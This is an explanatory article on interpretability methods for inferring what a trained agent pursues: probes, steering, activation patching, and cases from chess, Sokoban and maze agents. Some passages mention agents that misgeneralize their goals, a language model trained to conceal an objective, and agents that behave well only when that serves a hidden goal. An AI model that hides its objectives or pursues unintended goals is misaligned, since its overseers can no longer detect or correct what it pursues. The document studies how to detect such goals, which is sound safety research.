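# Reading a trained system's goals from its internals when the goal concept has no human name

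## The task of finding what a system pursues when no existing word fits

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. One of its tasks is to work out what a network pursues. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design only the training process and, in almost all cases, do not understand the mechanisms it produces. A network rewarded for one thing can end up pursuing something else that people may have no word for.

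A goal is harder to find when no word exists for it. An investigator who checks whether a system pursues money, approval, or the coin at the end of a game level is working through a list of words. If the true goal isn't on the list, every check may come back negative. It is probably worse if one comes back roughly positive, because the investigator may then stop looking and settle on the wrong goal.

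### Activations and the tools for reading them

A neural network processes an input, such as an image or a sentence, in layers. Each layer takes the numbers from the layer before and computes new ones, called activations. Activations change with the input, while the network's weights, the settings that training adjusts, stay fixed after training. If a layer computes 1,000 numbers, its activations on one input form a point in a 1,000-dimensional space.

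A direction in that space is a pattern of change across many numbers, some rising and others falling in fixed proportion. Researchers turned to directions because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Under the linear representation hypothesis, networks represent concepts as directions, a longer vector represents a more intense concept, and the sum of two vectors represents both concepts together. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) refers to a large body of evidence for this in language models. But the hypothesis is too strong as a claim about every concept, and Sharkey and colleagues cite work that refutes it for some models. Tools that look only for directions may miss a goal that a network encodes in some other way.

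A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a labelled property from activations. A researcher collects inputs, labels each one (for example, as past tense or not), records the activations x, and fits a candidate direction w and a threshold b so that w·x exceeds b when the property is present. If the probe scores well, the activations carry information correlated with the label, but the network may not use that information. A probe also needs labels, so someone must have the concept before the search begins.

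A steering vector is a vector that researchers add to or subtract from a network's activations, while the network runs, to change its behaviour. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) describes a common way to make one, which is to take the difference between activations on two contrasting sets of inputs. This difference can mix several behavioural directions. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) presents steering as one of the most direct ways to find out whether a representation influences the output or merely correlates with it. In this kind of causal test, researchers change a representation and check whether behaviour changes as the hypothesis predicts.

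A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network, trained without labels, that approximates the activation vector x as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. It first computes f(x) = σ(Wx + b), where f has many more entries than x and the function σ leaves most of them at zero. It then rebuilds x by adding up the dictionary vectors, each weighted by its entry in f. Training reduces both the reconstruction error and the amount of activity in f. The method is based on a conjecture called superposition, which is that networks can represent more things than they have dimensions if only a few are active at once.

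Each dictionary item is a feature that is inactive on most inputs. It has an index number but no name, so someone has to look at the inputs that activate it and propose a description. The dictionary is also incomplete. In an experiment reported by Sharkey and colleagues, researchers replaced some of the language model GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million features. The model then predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

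To use a probe, an investigator picks a human concept and looks for the part of the network that matches it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead picks out parts of the network, and the investigator then has to work out what they mean. If a goal has no name, the investigator has to start from the parts or from the system's behaviour.

### Goals in behaviour and goals in the network

Nobody has shown that a trained network wants anything, so the word "goal" needs care. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to conceal an objective and had teams search for it. They define objectives by behaviour, so a model has an objective if it keeps working towards that objective in many different settings, including some absent from training. A model may have several objectives, which may conflict, and it need not represent them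 internally.

The clause about settings absent from training is mainly what distinguishes an objective from a set of habits. A model that does whatever its graders rate highly and a model that only repeats the habits its graders rewarded behave alike in training. If both are then told about a newly discovered preference of the graders, only the model with the objective changes its behaviour to match.

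*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) uses a more demanding definition, under which a policy (the rule by which a system picks its actions) plans towards internally represented goals if it consistently selects behaviours by predicting whether they will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. Their example is PlaNet, an agent that generates many candidate action sequences, predicts with one learned model where each would lead, and scores the predicted result with another. If the scoring model has learned a robust representation of desirable outcomes, researchers know the goal is represented there. Many networks don't have separate models for predicting and scoring, and Ngo and colleagues call it an open question how far those networks plan in this sense.

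A system can have a goal in the behavioural sense even if a search of its activations finds no representation of that goal. Many separate habits that all favour the same outcome would be enough to produce the behaviour. Each investigation therefore has to establish whether there is an internal representation to find.

### Why behaviour in training cannot settle the matter

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on a video game that rewarded it only for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, and it generally ignored the coin. This is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its capabilities in a new environment but pursues a goal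 other than the one the reward specified. Such a failure is usually more worrying than one in which the agent breaks down.

A system can learn an unintended goal even when its training reward is correct. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that was rewarded correctly throughout training and learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When paired with a partner that used the wrong order, the agent still followed it and accumulated penalties.

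In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalise the difficulty by representing two goals as utility functions U and Ũ, which assign scores to outcomes. A set of training settings is ambiguous between the two goals if exactly the same policies are optimal for both in every setting in the set. If the set is ambiguous, and pursuing Ũ scores very badly under U somewhere outside it, then a training procedure that may return any agent that performs optimally in training may return one that pursues Ũ outside the set. The result follows almost directly from the definition, because optimal behaviour in training fits both goals equally well.

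More varied training helps. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved how well the agent generalized. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) identifies "distinguishing" levels, where pursuing the true goal and pursuing a substitute lead to different behavior. But researchers need some idea of the substitute goal to build such a level on purpose, just as someone had to suspect that the coin's position mattered before moving it.

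Naming a goal is already difficult in these small games. Langosco and colleagues describe the coin agent's goal as moving right, but they acknowledge that moving towards a tall, left-facing wall would explain the same runs. They needed further experiments to favour the first description. In another of their tests, an agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of cases. A goal of seeking yellow things fits that result, but so does any other goal that ranks the yellow gem above the red line.

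Behaviour has other weaknesses as evidence of a system's goals. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) states that no established method exists for reliably attributing goals to such systems. An agent that keeps failing may have the goal but lack the ability. An agent with an unwanted goal may behave well whenever good behaviour serves that goal. These are reasons to examine an agent's internals. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) did this with one of Langosco's maze agents in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. They could partly redirect the agent's route by editing its activations.

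### Concepts people have and concepts machines have

What an investigator finds inside a trained system may not match anything familiar. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched the chess program AlphaZero for concepts new to human players. They describe human knowledge (H) and machine knowledge (M) as sets that overlap in M∩H, with M−H containing the knowledge only the machine has. They think most interpretability research has tried to fit all of M into the overlap, with limited success. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that is useful for solving a task, with the irrelevant parts removed. For example, someone who grasps the concept of a beak can use it to identify birds.

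Schut and colleagues remark that communicating what lies in M−H may require new language. Their sets describe knowledge rather than vocabulary, though, and people recognise many things they cannot name. An unnamed concept is one the system uses but no existing human word or short phrase picks out accurately, whether or not a person could learn to recognise it. An investigator without a name for what a network is doing could be in any of three situations, and the concept is unnamed in this sense only in the last two.

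Sometimes a word exists, but the investigator does not know to look for it. Sharkey and colleagues describe a small network trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. A person might solve such sums by carrying digits, but probing the network for carried digits would have missed its actual method. It had learned to use Fourier transforms, which rewrite numbers as combinations of waves. Mathematicians had long had the vocabulary for this method, but researchers understood only in retrospect that the network was using it.

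Sometimes only a longer description fits. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) reports fifteen neurons in one layer of the image-recognition network InceptionV1 that nobody had expected to find. They respond to fine, busy texture on one side and smooth or blurred texture on the other. This often happens where a sharp object stands against a blurred background, but the neurons also respond to a change of texture where no object ends, so "boundary detector" would be inaccurate. The researchers tested the longer description with artificial images, varying the angle and the contrast between the two textures, and the results matched it.

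Those neurons detect something without pursuing it, but goals can need the same treatment. In one of the games that Shah and colleagues built, an agent earns reward for apples and can pick up shields against monsters. The researchers trained it on short episodes, in which monsters were almost always present. In longer episodes, where the monsters had often been destroyed, it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. It did not ignore the change entirely, and the researchers place its goal somewhere in the middle of a range from "shields always" to "shields while there are monsters". Their summary table gives the goal as collecting apples and shields, a shorter description that omits how the agent's pursuit of shields depended partly on monsters.

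Some concepts may have no description in existing vocabulary that a person can understand and apply to a new case. Without that condition the claim would be false, since a printout of the network's weights describes everything it computes. The claim is hard to establish because an investigator who has failed to find a usable description cannot easily tell whether the vocabulary is lacking or the search was too short.

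### The origin in eliciting latent knowledge

Much of the current framing comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published in December 2021. It describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A learned predictor forecasts what the camera will show after any sequence of actions. Some sequences keep the diamond safe. Others swap in a fake or tamper with the camera, but the forecast video looks just as good. To forecast correctly, the predictor must somehow keep track of the tampering, and the problem is how to train it to report the tampering.

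"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" contrasts two things that training might produce. A direct translator converts the predictor's internal variables into human concepts. If the predictor stores what occupies each point (x, y, z) and the human thinks in terms of "inside the vault", the translator finds the diamond among the points and reports which human category covers its position. A human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video. The two give identical answers on every training case that people judge correctly, so those answers can't show which one training produced. The same ambiguity arises when the coin is always at the right-hand wall and an agent could have learned to pursue either.

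In 2021, ARC described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. The two may divide the world up differently, which ARC called ontology mismatch. An AI might reason about atoms where people see objects, or about social forces without reference to individual beliefs. Christiano and colleagues worried most about "messy" mismatches, in which people wouldn't recognise the AI's categories as abstractions at all. Such categories would be the hardest kind of unnamed concept, but ARC presented them as a possibility, not a finding.

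In the vault example, people already have the word "diamond" but don't know how the machine encodes it. When a goal has no name, they have to start from the machine's encoding, and there may be no human word to translate it into. A system could honestly answer every question about the diamond, and its developers might still not know what to ask to find out what it pursues.

Friedl and colleagues have since proved that no training strategy based only on feedback about an agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest reporter, even if the feedback is perfect during training. Their proof sets ontology mismatch aside by assuming that developers and agent share the same variables and a common language for them, so the difficulty exists even when everything has a name.

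### An invented example

Suppose an agent moves around a room and collects some of the items in it. It collects exactly those whose hidden quantity q exceeds 0.5, which is true of half of all items. The investigator has never heard of q. The 20 items in training happen to be distributed like this:

| | q above 0.5 (collected) | q at or below 0.5 (left) |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 9 | 1 |
| Other colours | 1 | 9 |

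The investigator watches the agent and concludes that it collects red things. This fits 18 of the 20 items, since the agent takes nine red ones and leaves nine that aren't red. The other two don't fit, but the investigator could easily blame them on the agent's clumsiness.

If the agent moves to a room where colour is independent of q, half of the red items have q above 0.5, so the prediction that it will take a red item is right half the time. Half of the other items have q at or below 0.5, so the prediction that it will leave one of them is also right half the time. The description's accuracy has fallen from 90% to 50%, although the agent has not changed.

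To do better, the investigator first has to locate a representation. A probe for redness can mislead, because "red" and "q above 0.5" agree on 18 of 20 items in training, so a probe that read only q would score 90% as a detector of red. It is safer to use a room where colour varies freely, label items by whether the agent took them, and look for a direction that separates the two groups, which doesn't require a word for q.

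The next step is a causal test. The investigator takes an item that the agent would leave, pushes the agent's activations along the candidate direction, and sees whether the agent now collects it. If it does, the direction affects behaviour, but it could represent either the agent's reading of q or its decision to collect, since pushing on either would have the same effect. Tests on earlier layers, or on items that the agent has seen but cannot yet reach, could help distinguish the two.

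The investigator then has to describe the quantity q. If q turns out to be mass divided by volume, the investigator only has to think of the word "density". If q is twice the height minus a third of the width, with a correction for items near a wall, a sentence can describe it. If q blends four hundred measurements in a pattern that nobody can make out, the investigator may be able to point to the direction and switch collecting on and off, yet still have no better description than "it collects red things".

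## Probing for goals and plans that already have names

An investigator who suspects a particular goal can train a probe for it. In the invented room, a probe for redness would score 90% while reading only q, so researchers have to interpret a good score before drawing conclusions about an agent's goal. That interpretation depends largely on where the labels come from and what the researchers compare the score with.

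### How researchers train, score and check a probe

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the procedure with a chess program. It defines a concept as a function c that assigns a number to every chess position, such as 1 when the side to move has both its bishops and 0 otherwise, or a graded score for king safety. The researchers run the network on up to 100,000 positions, record the activations z at one layer, and look for weights w and a constant b that bring w·z + b as close to c as possible. For a graded concept, they minimise the average of (w·z + b − c)² plus a penalty on the total size of the weights, which pushes most of them to zero. They need the penalty because each layer has 16,384 activations, and a probe that used them all could fit its training positions by luck. They then test the probe on positions that were not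 used to train it.

Probes for graded concepts get a score called r², which is 1 minus the ratio of the probe's squared error to the squared error of always guessing the average. A perfect probe scores 1 and a useless one scores about 0. For yes-or-no concepts, McGrath and colleagues use equal numbers of yes and no examples and report twice the accuracy minus one, so an accuracy of 85% becomes 0.7 and coin-flipping scores 0.

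A probe can still score well by learning the task itself rather than by reading what the network represents. Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this effect in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, using probes that read parts of speech from a language model's activations. They assigned each word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag and trained probes to predict the tags. Because the tags were random, a probe could succeed only by memorising them.

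| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Difference (selectivity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The more powerful probe gained a tenth of a point on the real task but became far better at memorising, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about the language model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, still presents selectivity as the way to put a probe's accuracy in context, and researchers now adapt the random labels to the shortcut they want to rule out. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used controls to check whether a probe might only detect how far along a chain of reasoning a state came from. One control gave all states at the same position the same random label, and another shuffled the real labels among states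 at the same position.

Training a probe on random labels doesn't show whether the network did any useful work, since the property might be just as easy to read from the input. McGrath and colleagues therefore train the same probe on the raw board as well. A network computes everything from the position, so it cannot add information about it, but it can make that information easier to use. They compare this to an image with scrambled or encrypted pixels, which contains as much information as the original but is much harder to use. If a probe does better on activations than on the raw board, the network's processing has made the property easier to read with a simple probe. A copy of the network with random weights is another useful baseline, because spreading an input over thousands of numbers can help a probe even when the network has learned nothing.

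None of these controls changes what the probe is trained to detect, because training fits every weight in w to the c that the investigator chose. Adding a hundred more concepts extends the search only to other concepts that somebody already knew how to compute.

### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

McGrath and colleagues chose AlphaZero because it had learned chess entirely by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. An image classifier, by contrast, might hold human concepts simply because people trained it on human categories.

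Most of their concepts came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program with a hand-written evaluation function, and they added 116 of their own. They probed every layer at many points in training. After 64,000 of the million training steps, a probe ten layers in could predict Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position with an r² above 0.75. The opponent's threats of immediate checkmate became steadily easier to read in deeper layers. Other concepts never became readable, including the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a bishop.

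For a few concepts, such as threats and material imbalances, the linear probe's score peaked in an early layer and then fell sharply. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network either uses the information and then discards it, or re-encodes it in a non-linear form that a linear probe cannot detect. They didn't determine which. They also stress that their method measures correlation and does not show that AlphaZero uses any of these concepts to choose its moves.

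### Do deep layers use alien concepts?

*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar fall in a different network and draws a much bolder conclusion, that deeper layers "drift toward alien representations". The network is a transformer with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. The researchers probed it using positions that experts had labelled with six strategic concepts, such as control of the centre and knight outposts (squares where a knight is hard to dislodge). Probes identified the concepts with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers, but accuracy had typically dropped to between 50% and 65% by layer 15 of 18. The training data pairs each board that shows a concept with one that doesn't, so guessing would score about 50%.

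A probe's failure to find six human concepts doesn't establish that claim, which would be direct evidence of concepts with no human name if it were right. The two explanations that McGrath and colleagues gave for AlphaZero apply here too.

The first possibility is that the network discards the concept. It must output a move, and once it has computed how much an outpost is worth, it may no longer need to represent that the outpost exists. We would then expect a drop near the output, and the deep layers could be full of ordinary information, such as which piece to move where.

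Non-linear coding is harder to assess. Two of the three probes that Lomasov and colleagues used are linear, and both read the activations only at the token for the chosen move. The third is a small neural network that reads all 79 tokens. Its accuracy also falls with depth, but this can't rule out that late layers code the information non-linearly or hold it at other tokens, because the probe also does badly in early layers, where the information is clearly present. On standard positions it identifies pawn play in the centre with 67% accuracy, against 86% for the best linear probe. Its inputs include everything the linear probes read, and with suitable weights it could behave almost exactly like one of them, so the gap must come from how it was trained, perhaps with too little data or too heavy a penalty on its weights.

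The 85% accuracy in early layers is also hard to interpret, because Lomasov and colleagues report no baseline on the raw board or on an untrained network. How far the pawns have advanced can be read almost directly from their positions, so a probe might do well on it before the network has computed anything. In that case, the 85% would show that early layers are close to the input, not that they represent chess as people do. Hewitt and Liang give a more general reason to distrust comparisons between layers. In their experiments, the first layer of a language model beat the second on accuracy, 97.2% to 96.6%, but the second was more selective, 31.4 to 26.0. Ranking the layers by accuracy alone would have given the wrong order, or at least left it in doubt.

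Lomasov and colleagues also tested their probes on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting squares, and found lower accuracy. They take this to mean that the model had memorised patterns rather than understood principles, but a probe trained on ordinary boards may also fail on unusual ones because the probe generalises badly. They describe the loss as 10–20%, though their results show drops of about 1 to 12 percentage points, and they had only 40 Chess960 positions for each concept.

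The alien reading could still be true, but it lacks positive evidence, such as a direction in the deep layers that drives the choice of move and matches no known concept. Schut and colleagues looked for that kind of evidence by searching AlphaZero for concepts without labels. Discarding seems the most likely explanation based on the probe scores alone. AlphaZero also counts against any general rule that depth makes a network less human, since McGrath and colleagues found that the threat of checkmate became more readable in deeper layers.

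### Plans and goals

Much of the best evidence from probing concerns plans, which are easily mistaken for goals. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) defines a plan as a sequence of future actions. A chess program that plays to win changes its plan in every position while its goal stays the same. Another program, built to capture as many pieces as possible, might follow the same plan for several moves and then choose different moves.

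Plans are easier to probe for than goals. They vary from input to input, and researchers can label them easily by watching what the agent does next. If an agent has one fixed goal, every example has the same label, so a probe has no contrast to learn from. Researchers therefore tend to probe for something related to the goal, such as a target's location or distance. An agent can represent that information without pursuing the target. For example, the agent that ran past the coin to the right-hand wall may well have represented where the coin was.

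### Look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero

Leela Chess Zero is a strong chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) removed the search and asked whether the network alone had learned to look ahead. They started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network did not, because they judged these the least likely to be solvable with simple rules of thumb.

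A probe on the chess network Leela predicted the move a player would make after the opponent's next reply with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached 15% on a copy of Leela with random weights. Guessing among the 64 squares would be right less than 2% of the time, so a probe can extract some information even from an untrained network, but most of the 92% reflects what Leela learned. Accuracy peaked after layer 12 of 15, so a concept familiar to any human player was most readable deep in the network.

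Jenner and colleagues then ran causal tests. Leela has separate activations for each square of the board. They made a small change to a position, such as adding or removing a piece, and copied the activations for one square from the altered position into Leela's processing of the original. This is called activation patching. Patching the square where the later move would land lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average in layer 10, enough to cut a 50% probability to 13%. Patching the most influential of the 61 squares with no special role in each puzzle had an average effect of 0.55. The representation of the future move therefore helps to determine the present one, at least in puzzles chosen to require looking ahead.

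*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the analysis to the fifth and seventh moves of a sequence, counting both players' moves. The probe's accuracy declined with distance and was low by the seventh move, though still higher than for a network with random weights. In positions with two roughly equal options, disrupting the later move of one line often made Leela favour the other, which suggests that the network evaluates more than one line. Accuracy also dropped sharply at the last layer, which Cruz attributes to the output stage mostly needing the next move. This is the same discarding explanation, in a case where there is no reason to call the last layer alien. Probes could also read the opponent's replies, but patching gave no conclusive evidence that Leela used them.

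A network can represent a good plan, use it to some extent, and then play something else. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, passed Leela's intermediate activations through its own output stage to see which move the network would have chosen at each layer. In many puzzles, the correct move ranked first at some middle layer but not at the final one. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, and look-ahead still seemed to be working in them. A probe could read the later move of the winning line with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles, and patching produced a similar pattern of effects.

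Most forgotten puzzles called for a sacrifice, and Leela usually played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues attribute this to learned priors for safe play that dominate in the last layers. To test the idea, they shifted the activations in layer 13 to make Leela respond less to the opponent's threats, and it then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. The search that produces Leela's training targets put 93.1% of its weight on the correct move when run on these puzzles, so the priors don't seem to come from a fault in the training objective.

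The causal evidence is good, but the investigators supplied the label "safety". Sandmann and colleagues say that Leela's own representation of safety is unknown, and used Stockfish's hand-written terms as stand-ins. Steering with some other concepts also helped, though less. On a general set of puzzles, the push against threats also let Leela solve about a third of those that no layer had previously solved, so the push does more than undo an override. Whatever the late layers favour overlaps with what people call playing safe. A probe for the plan would have missed this preference and predicted the wrong move.

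### Box-pushing plans in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle in which an agent pushes boxes onto targets and cannot pull them back, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent with no built-in model of the game. They trained linear probes to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. The probes were far more accurate when trained on the agent's activations than on the raw board. Their combined predictions formed connected paths from boxes to targets, and the researchers could steer the agent by writing a different path into its activations.

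Taufeeque and colleagues measured both prediction and causal influence in a similar agent. The F1 score in the table combines the share of true cases a probe detects with the share of its positive predictions that are correct. The causal effect is the share of cases in which changing the activations along the probe's direction changed the agent's action to match.

| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Average causal effect |
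|---|---|---|
| Direction of box pushes | 86.4 | 49.3% |
| Direction of the agent's moves | 72.3 | 7.1% |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5% |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6% |

The probe for the next box predicts a little better than the one for the agent's moves but has even less influence. Readers could not have worked out the probes' influence, in the right-hand column, from their predictive accuracy, in the left-hand one.

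A weak causal effect is also ambiguous, because the probe may have found a poor direction to intervene on. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), the researchers inspected all 96 channels of the agent's hidden state without probes. Each channel is a map with one value per square, and many directly marked the future paths of boxes or of the agent. Changing the agent-movement channels redirected the agent in 53.2% of cases, compared with at most 20.7% for the earlier probe. The researchers found no interpretation for 21 of the channels.

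Some of the agent's channels mark where the targets are, but this is information about the board rather than the agent's goal. In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues also looked for a representation of how good each plan was and could not find one. These studies reveal the agent's plan in detail, but they have not located what makes it favour one outcome over another.

### A language model in a grid world

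Arghal and colleagues (2026) made the most direct attempt to probe a language-model agent for goal-related information. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, a text map of a grid showing the walls, the model's position and a goal square, and asked it to reach the goal one step at a time. The grids ranged from 7×7 to 15×15, and the model could always see the whole map.

To recover what the model represented, the researchers took activations from just before it began its written reasoning and added the coordinates of one cell. They used a probe to classify that cell as containing the agent, the goal, a wall or open space, or as lying outside a smaller grid. Repeating this for every cell produced a map. On 11×11 grids, a probe with a hidden layer of 1,024 units was right about 70% of the time, and 75.7% at best, while a linear probe was right 39.1% of the time.

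The stronger probe correctly identified 83–99% of the cells that held the goal. It also labelled neighbouring cells as the goal, so many of its positive answers were wrong. The cell it rated most likely was on average less than two steps from the true goal, even on the largest grids. The model evidently represents the goal's location only approximately.

Arghal and colleagues infer from the gap between the linear probe and the stronger one that the model encodes the map non-linearly. The linear probe's design may explain the gap just as well. The probe adds a contribution from the activations to one from the cell's coordinates, so a change in the activations shifts the score for "goal" by the same amount in every cell. It therefore can't use the activations to tell which cell holds the goal, even if they encode the goal's row and column linearly. The linear probe did about as well as the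 stronger one at predicting the distance to the goal, a task that didn't require matching activations to coordinates.

Arghal and colleagues next asked whether the agent's actions made sense given the decoded map. On average, 82.5% of its actions were optimal on that map. Of the agent's mistakes in the real grid, 57.9% would have been correct on the decoded one, which they take as a sign that many failures come from an inaccurate internal picture of the grid rather than from a lack of goal-directedness. This is plausible, but with only four possible moves, some mistakes will be correct on a wrong map by chance. The agent's actions were also optimal more often on the true grid (about 87%, averaged over grid sizes) than on the decoded one, so some of the decoded map's errors probably come from the probe.

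A separate decoder predicted the agent's next ten actions all at once, so it could not guess each action from the one before. Using activations from after the model's reasoning, it got the next action right 66.5% of the time, compared with 41.5% before reasoning and 25% for guessing. Longer plans were much harder to decode. At best, the decoder got the first five actions all right 7.3% of the time, using activations from before reasoning, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. The accuracy of the decoded map fell from 75% before reasoning to 60% after it. The model seems to lose some information about the grid as it chooses a move, which would be another case of a concept becoming harder to decode after the model has used it.

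The causal tests were mostly negative. Arghal and colleagues moved the agent or the goal in the text and patched the resulting activations into the original run. Patching any single layer changed none of 456 actions, while patching all layers at once always worked. The information that guides the model is probably spread over many layers. A probe can read the goal's location from one layer, but patching that layer alone does not redirect the agent.

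For some behavioural tests, Arghal and colleagues used grids containing a key that opened nothing. The model collected the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves went towards it. They conjecture that the model had learned the usual link between keys and progress in games. The probe had no category for keys, only for agent, goal, wall, open space and padding. Someone reading only the decoded maps would have seen the assigned goal and had no reason to suspect that the model was drawn to anything else.

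### What a high score and a low score license

Suppose a probe scores high on a layer, and clearly higher than probes trained on the raw input, on an untrained network or with random labels. We can then say that, on inputs like those tested, the layer carries information that correlates with the label, in a form simple enough for that probe to decode. This is a good reason to run a causal test, but it doesn't show that the agent pursues what the label names.

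A successful probe also doesn't show that the network has that concept rather than a closely related one. McGrath and colleagues point out how hard it can be to separate related concepts, even in chess. Suppose a queen is shielding its own king and is open to capture. Moving the queen out of danger would put the king in check, so a researcher can't edit the board to change one concept without changing another.

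A low score shows only that one kind of probe, trained on a certain amount of data, failed to read one label from one place in the network. The information could be in another layer or at another token, or the probe could be too simple for the way the network encodes it. Researchers can check those possibilities by probing other layers and tokens and by using stronger probes with random-label controls. If the concept still doesn't appear, it becomes believable that the network doesn't represent it. That would rule out one named candidate without describing what the network represents instead.

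Middling probe scores may be the most useful for someone who suspects that the right concept has no name. McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where their probe for Stockfish's assessment made its worst errors. In all twelve where the probe was far too favourable to White, Black's queen could be taken, often for nothing. Stockfish evaluates such a position as it stands and leaves the capture to its search, while AlphaZero's network apparently takes some account of the coming capture. The errors therefore showed where the network's own quantity differed from the human label. But the researchers could see the pattern because a chess player easily spots a queen about to be captured. Errors that shared a feature nobody recognised would have looked like noise.

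## Editing a maze agent's activations to find what it seeks

Mini and colleagues had to find activations that followed their maze agent's apparent target before they could redirect it. It was harder to say exactly what the agent was pursuing than to steer it.

### The maze network

The agent is a mouse that looks for cheese in a maze, which Langosco and colleagues adapted from a standard benchmark. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* traces the idea behind their version to Hubinger's 2019 proposal for a navigation task in which a location could stand in for the intended goal. The network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. It receives a 64×64 colour picture of the maze and outputs probabilities for moving up, down, left or right, or staying put. During training, the mouse earned a reward only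 by reaching the cheese, which was always in the top-right 5×5 squares.

In testing, the cheese could be anywhere in the maze. The mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner instead. In some mazes it reached neither.

Langosco and colleagues trained 15 of these networks, with cheese regions ranging from 1×1 to 15×15. Alex Turner, who supervised the project, reports that the 1×1 network never goes out of its way for cheese, presumably because going to the corner always earned the reward. For the 5×5 network, going to the corner did not always earn the reward, since the cheese might be on any open square of the region.

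### Predicting the mouse's choice

Mini and colleagues began with behaviour. In many mazes there is a "decision square", where the path to the cheese and the path to the corner separate. The researchers ran the mouse in 10,000 mazes and kept the 5,239 that had a decision square and cheese outside the training region. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these, so someone who always predicted "cheese" would be right that often. A logistic regression reached 82.4% using three distances:

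- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

The mouse was less likely to reach the cheese when any of these was larger. The distance from cheese to corner mattered most. Leaving it out reduced accuracy to 75.9%, while leaving out either of the others reduced it by less than a percentage point. Mini and colleagues conclude that the mouse has several goals and that the maze's layout influences which one it pursues.

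The researchers also infer that seeing cheese nearby triggers the pursuit, because an efficient route planner would count steps and ignore straight-line distance. This inference is less secure because step count and straight-line distance to the decision square have a correlation of 0.89, so a regression can't easily separate them. When the researchers repeated the analysis on 13 of the networks, the coefficient for straight-line distance to the decision square was zero in three and had the opposite sign in one. The other two coefficients kept the same sign in all 13.

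The regression predicts only whether the mouse reaches the cheese. It groups runs that end at the corner with runs that end anywhere else away from the cheese, so it doesn't establish that the alternative goal is the corner.

### Channels that follow the cheese

One layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels. Each is a 16×16 grid that roughly maps onto the maze, which makes 32,768 activations in total. When Mini and colleagues moved the cheese, the positive values in 11 of the channels moved with it.

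The researchers tested whether these channels affect the mouse's choices by tracking the cheese. They used activation resampling, replacing the eleven channels' values with values from another maze, much as Jenner and colleagues did with chess positions. If the channels carry only the cheese's position, values from a maze with different walls but cheese in the same place should change nothing, while values from a maze with the cheese elsewhere should make the mouse act as if the cheese had moved. Across 200 mazes, the most likely action at the decision square changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was elsewhere and in 11% when it was in the same place.

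The 40% is hard to judge without knowing how often moving the real cheese would change the action. It might not change if the new position is in the same direction, or if the mouse ignores cheese there. The 11% suggests that the channels also carry something other than the cheese's position.

A second measurement gave weaker results. The researchers averaged the change in action probabilities over every open square in 30 mazes:

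| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven other channels, chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

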